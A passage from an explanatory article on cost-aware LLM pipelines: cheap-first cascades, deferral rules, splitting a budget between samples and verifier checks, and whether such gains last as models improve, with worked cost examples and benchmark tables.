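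A cascade contributes more when the cheap model is clearly weaker. *Weak-Model Critic-Comparator* reports that the very small model GPT-5.4 nano reached 76.4% on SWE-bench Verified by writing eight patches per issue and choosing one. This matched single attempts by Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The program chose using the results of running the patches, instead of asking the small model to rank its own work. This approach suits software, where running a candidate is inexpensive. With a less accurate verifier, the precision ceiling can keep a weak model below a strong one however many samples it draws.

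### Trying the small model first

A cheap-first cascade, such as FrugalGPT (2023), calls the large model only when the small model's answer looks doubtful, so only some questions incur the cost of extra calls.

Suppose the small model costs 1 cent per question and the large one 20 cents, and the program sends 30% of questions on to the large model. The small model is right on 93% of the questions it keeps, and the large model is right on 75% of those it receives. Then

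cost = 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7 cents

accuracy = 0.7 × 0.93 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 87.6%

The large model alone costs 20 cents per question and is right 88% of the time. The cascade costs 13 cents less and its accuracy is 0.4 percentage points lower, so the large model is worth its price only if a wrong answer costs more than $0.13 / 0.004, or $32.50.

This result depends on sending the right questions to the large model. Suppose the small model would have been right on half of the deferred questions, which makes it 80.1% accurate overall. If the program sent a random 30% of questions to the large model instead, accuracy would be only 82.5% at the same cost. Chen shows that a cascade does no better than this random mixture when a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one only half the time.

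Most programs defer when the small model's confidence is low. The better rule compares the two models. If V is the value of getting a right answer instead of a wrong one, the program should defer when

(p_large − p_small) · V > price of the large model

Here p_large and p_small are the two models' chances of answering this particular question correctly. Consider two questions, with V = $1 and a price of 20 cents:

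| | Small model right | Large model right | Gain from deferring | Worth 20 cents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 40% | 45% | 5 cents | No |
| Question B | 70% | 95% | 25 cents | Yes |

A rule that uses only the small model's confidence defers A before B, even though the large model hardly helps on A. Chen credits Jitkrittum and colleagues with working out the best rule for two models and showing that confidence alone can do worse. The best rule is hard to apply because the program has to predict whether the large model will be right before calling it, and the routers Chen tested were poor at predicting which model would be right.

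The small model can also be confident and wrong. In the main example, this happens on 4.9% of all questions, and the program doesn't send them to the large model. If users start asking a new kind of question and accuracy on the kept questions falls from 93% to 85%, overall accuracy falls to 82%. The cost stays at 7 cents as long as the program still defers 30% of questions, so a developer can't detect the drop from the cost. Regularly grading a sample of the answers kept from the small model can catch it.

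### Should the budget go to samples or checks?

When a program samples several answers to every question, each check uses money that could have bought another sample. The table uses the earlier verifier, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, on a question with p = 0.3, and assumes that a sample and a check each cost one unit. The program can check every candidate once or twice. With two checks, a candidate has to pass both, and the table assumes that the two checks' errors are independent.

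| Budget | Samples, one check each | Success | Samples, two checks each | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 57% | 2 | 43% |
| 12 | 6 | 73% | 4 | 66% |
| 18 | 9 | 78% | 6 | 80% |
| 30 | 15 | 79% | 10 | 92% |

With a small budget, the main problem is finding a right answer, so the program should draw more samples. With a large budget, precision with a single check per candidate is close to its maximum of 79%, and a second check helps more than extra samples. Correlated errors would make the second check less useful, so it would take a larger budget before it beat extra samples.

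The choice is easier when checking takes less computation. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of verifier on solutions from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. One has 1.5 billion parameters and outputs a single score for each solution it reads. The other, Heimdall, has 32 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Scoring 32 solutions with the small verifier added 2% to the computation needed to write them. Checking each solution once with Heimdall took over 50% more computation than writing all 32.

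The low-compute scores were not accurate enough to use alone, but they made a vote more accurate. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and on the science questions in GPQA.

| Way of choosing among 32 answers | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| No choice (one answer) | 51.9% | 56.9% |
| Highest score | 60.8% | 63.9% |
| Majority vote | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| Vote weighted by score | 68.8% | 65.0% |
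| Average score, with a penalty for rare answers | 69.1% | 65.6% |

The weighted vote adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer. Three solutions that agree and score 0.5 each therefore beat a single solution that scores 0.95, which protects against one wrong solution that the verifier overrates. The last method averages the scores for each answer and subtracts α · ln N / (n + 1), where N is the total number of solutions, n is the number that reach that answer, and α sets the size of the penalty.

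On AIME 2025, these combined methods beat Heimdall at equal computation up to about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations per problem. According to Montgomery and colleagues' figures, that is enough for about 34 solutions with scores that take little computation, or fewer than nine solutions that Heimdall checks twice each. At equal time on one graphics processor, the combined methods led by 15.3 points at 13.8 minutes per problem and by 2.8 points at 15.7 minutes. They lost their lead beyond about 22.5 minutes, when extra samples helped little and careful checking was worth the time it took.

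The best division therefore depends on the budget, the generator and the verifier. Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, estimates it from a small trial:

1. The developer collects a set of questions with known answers, draws typically 8 to 64 samples for each, and runs the verifier on them.
2. SPLIT estimates how much difficulty varies between questions, how often the available models fail on the same ones, and how often the verifier makes each kind of mistake.
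3. For each possible plan, it works out how many samples the budget buys. With one model, a budget B buys about B / (c + k · v) samples, where c is the price of a sample, v the price of a check and k the number of checks per sample.
4. It predicts each plan's success with the resampling formula, extended to cover several models and repeated checks, and chooses the best plan.

Inaccurate predictions can still rank the plans correctly. For example, an error that raises every plan's predicted success by five points leaves the ranking unchanged. Only errors that differ between plans can lead to a bad choice.

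Iyengar tested SPLIT on released samples from mathematics, science, programming and software agents. On new questions, its plans came within 0.02 to 0.8 points of the best plan in hindsight. Every fixed rule, including always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. SPLIT also stayed within 0.62 points of the best plan under five ways of pricing a sample, so its performance doesn't depend on one company's prices. But the trial adds to the cost, since drawing 64 samples on each of 100 questions takes 6,400 calls before the program answers any new questions, and someone has to supply the right answers.

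### Do the gains survive newer models?

A cascade can lose its advantage when a better model comes out. The writer Drew Breunig, quoted in Willison (2026), recalls that improving the software around a coding model used to feel "silly" because a new model would soon solve most of the same problems at the same price or less. He thinks this changed with Claude Fable, which was excellent but so expensive that developers began to consider which work needed it.

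In Kambhampati's work, o1-preview without a checker solved more of the ordinary Blocksworld puzzles than GPT-4 had with feedback from one. A developer who had built the feedback loop only to raise the success rate, and not to find out which plans were valid, no longer needed it.

Other gains have lasted longer. LLM-as-a-Verifier chose among five attempts by each of three models from 2026, and the last column shows the share of failures this removed.

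| Attempts by | Terminal-Bench version | One attempt | After selection | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.0 | 81.8% | 86.4% | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1 | 79% | 88.0% | 43% |

The first two rows come from Kwok and colleagues' April release and their later paper, both with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier. The gain fell from 4.6 points to 3.4, but that difference is about one task, which is too small to show a trend. All three models gained, though the third row isn't directly comparable with the other two because DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored its own attempts and used the corrected version of the benchmark.

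*The Self-Verification Cliff* suggests that better generators can leave more room for a verifier to improve accuracy. It tested two models on 86 AIME problems, with eight samples per problem. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer for 54.7% of the problems but, when it judged its own samples, selected a right one for only 41.9%. This was 36% of the possible gain over a single sample, which implies that a single sample was right about 35% of the time. Gemini-3.5-flash achieved 43% of its possible gain. The stronger of the two generators had the larger gap between the share of problems for which it produced a right answer and the share for which it selected one. Two models can't establish a general rule, and on any fixed set of problems the gap has to close eventually as generators improve, because a model that is right 99% of the time leaves at most one point to gain.

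Whether a gain lasts therefore depends partly on whether tasks get harder as models improve. Retrying barely helped GPT-6.2 Astra on the elementary prompts that Kelly and colleagues collected, but four attempts raised Fable 5's coverage on DeepSWE by 14 points. Checks that run code can also help a recent model on hard tasks. On CyberGym, where an agent must find an input that crashes a faulty program but not the repaired version, Sun and colleagues' checks increased the number of tasks GPT-5.6 Luna solved from 37 to 45 out of 50.

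A cascade also has a break-even volume, because someone has to build and maintain it. If the cheap-first cascade above takes $60,000 of work and saves 13 cents per question, it pays for itself after about 460,000 questions. At 10,000 questions a day, that takes 46 days, so the cascade is worth building even if a new model replaces it within six months. At 1,000 questions a day, it takes 15 months, and waiting for the next model may be cheaper.
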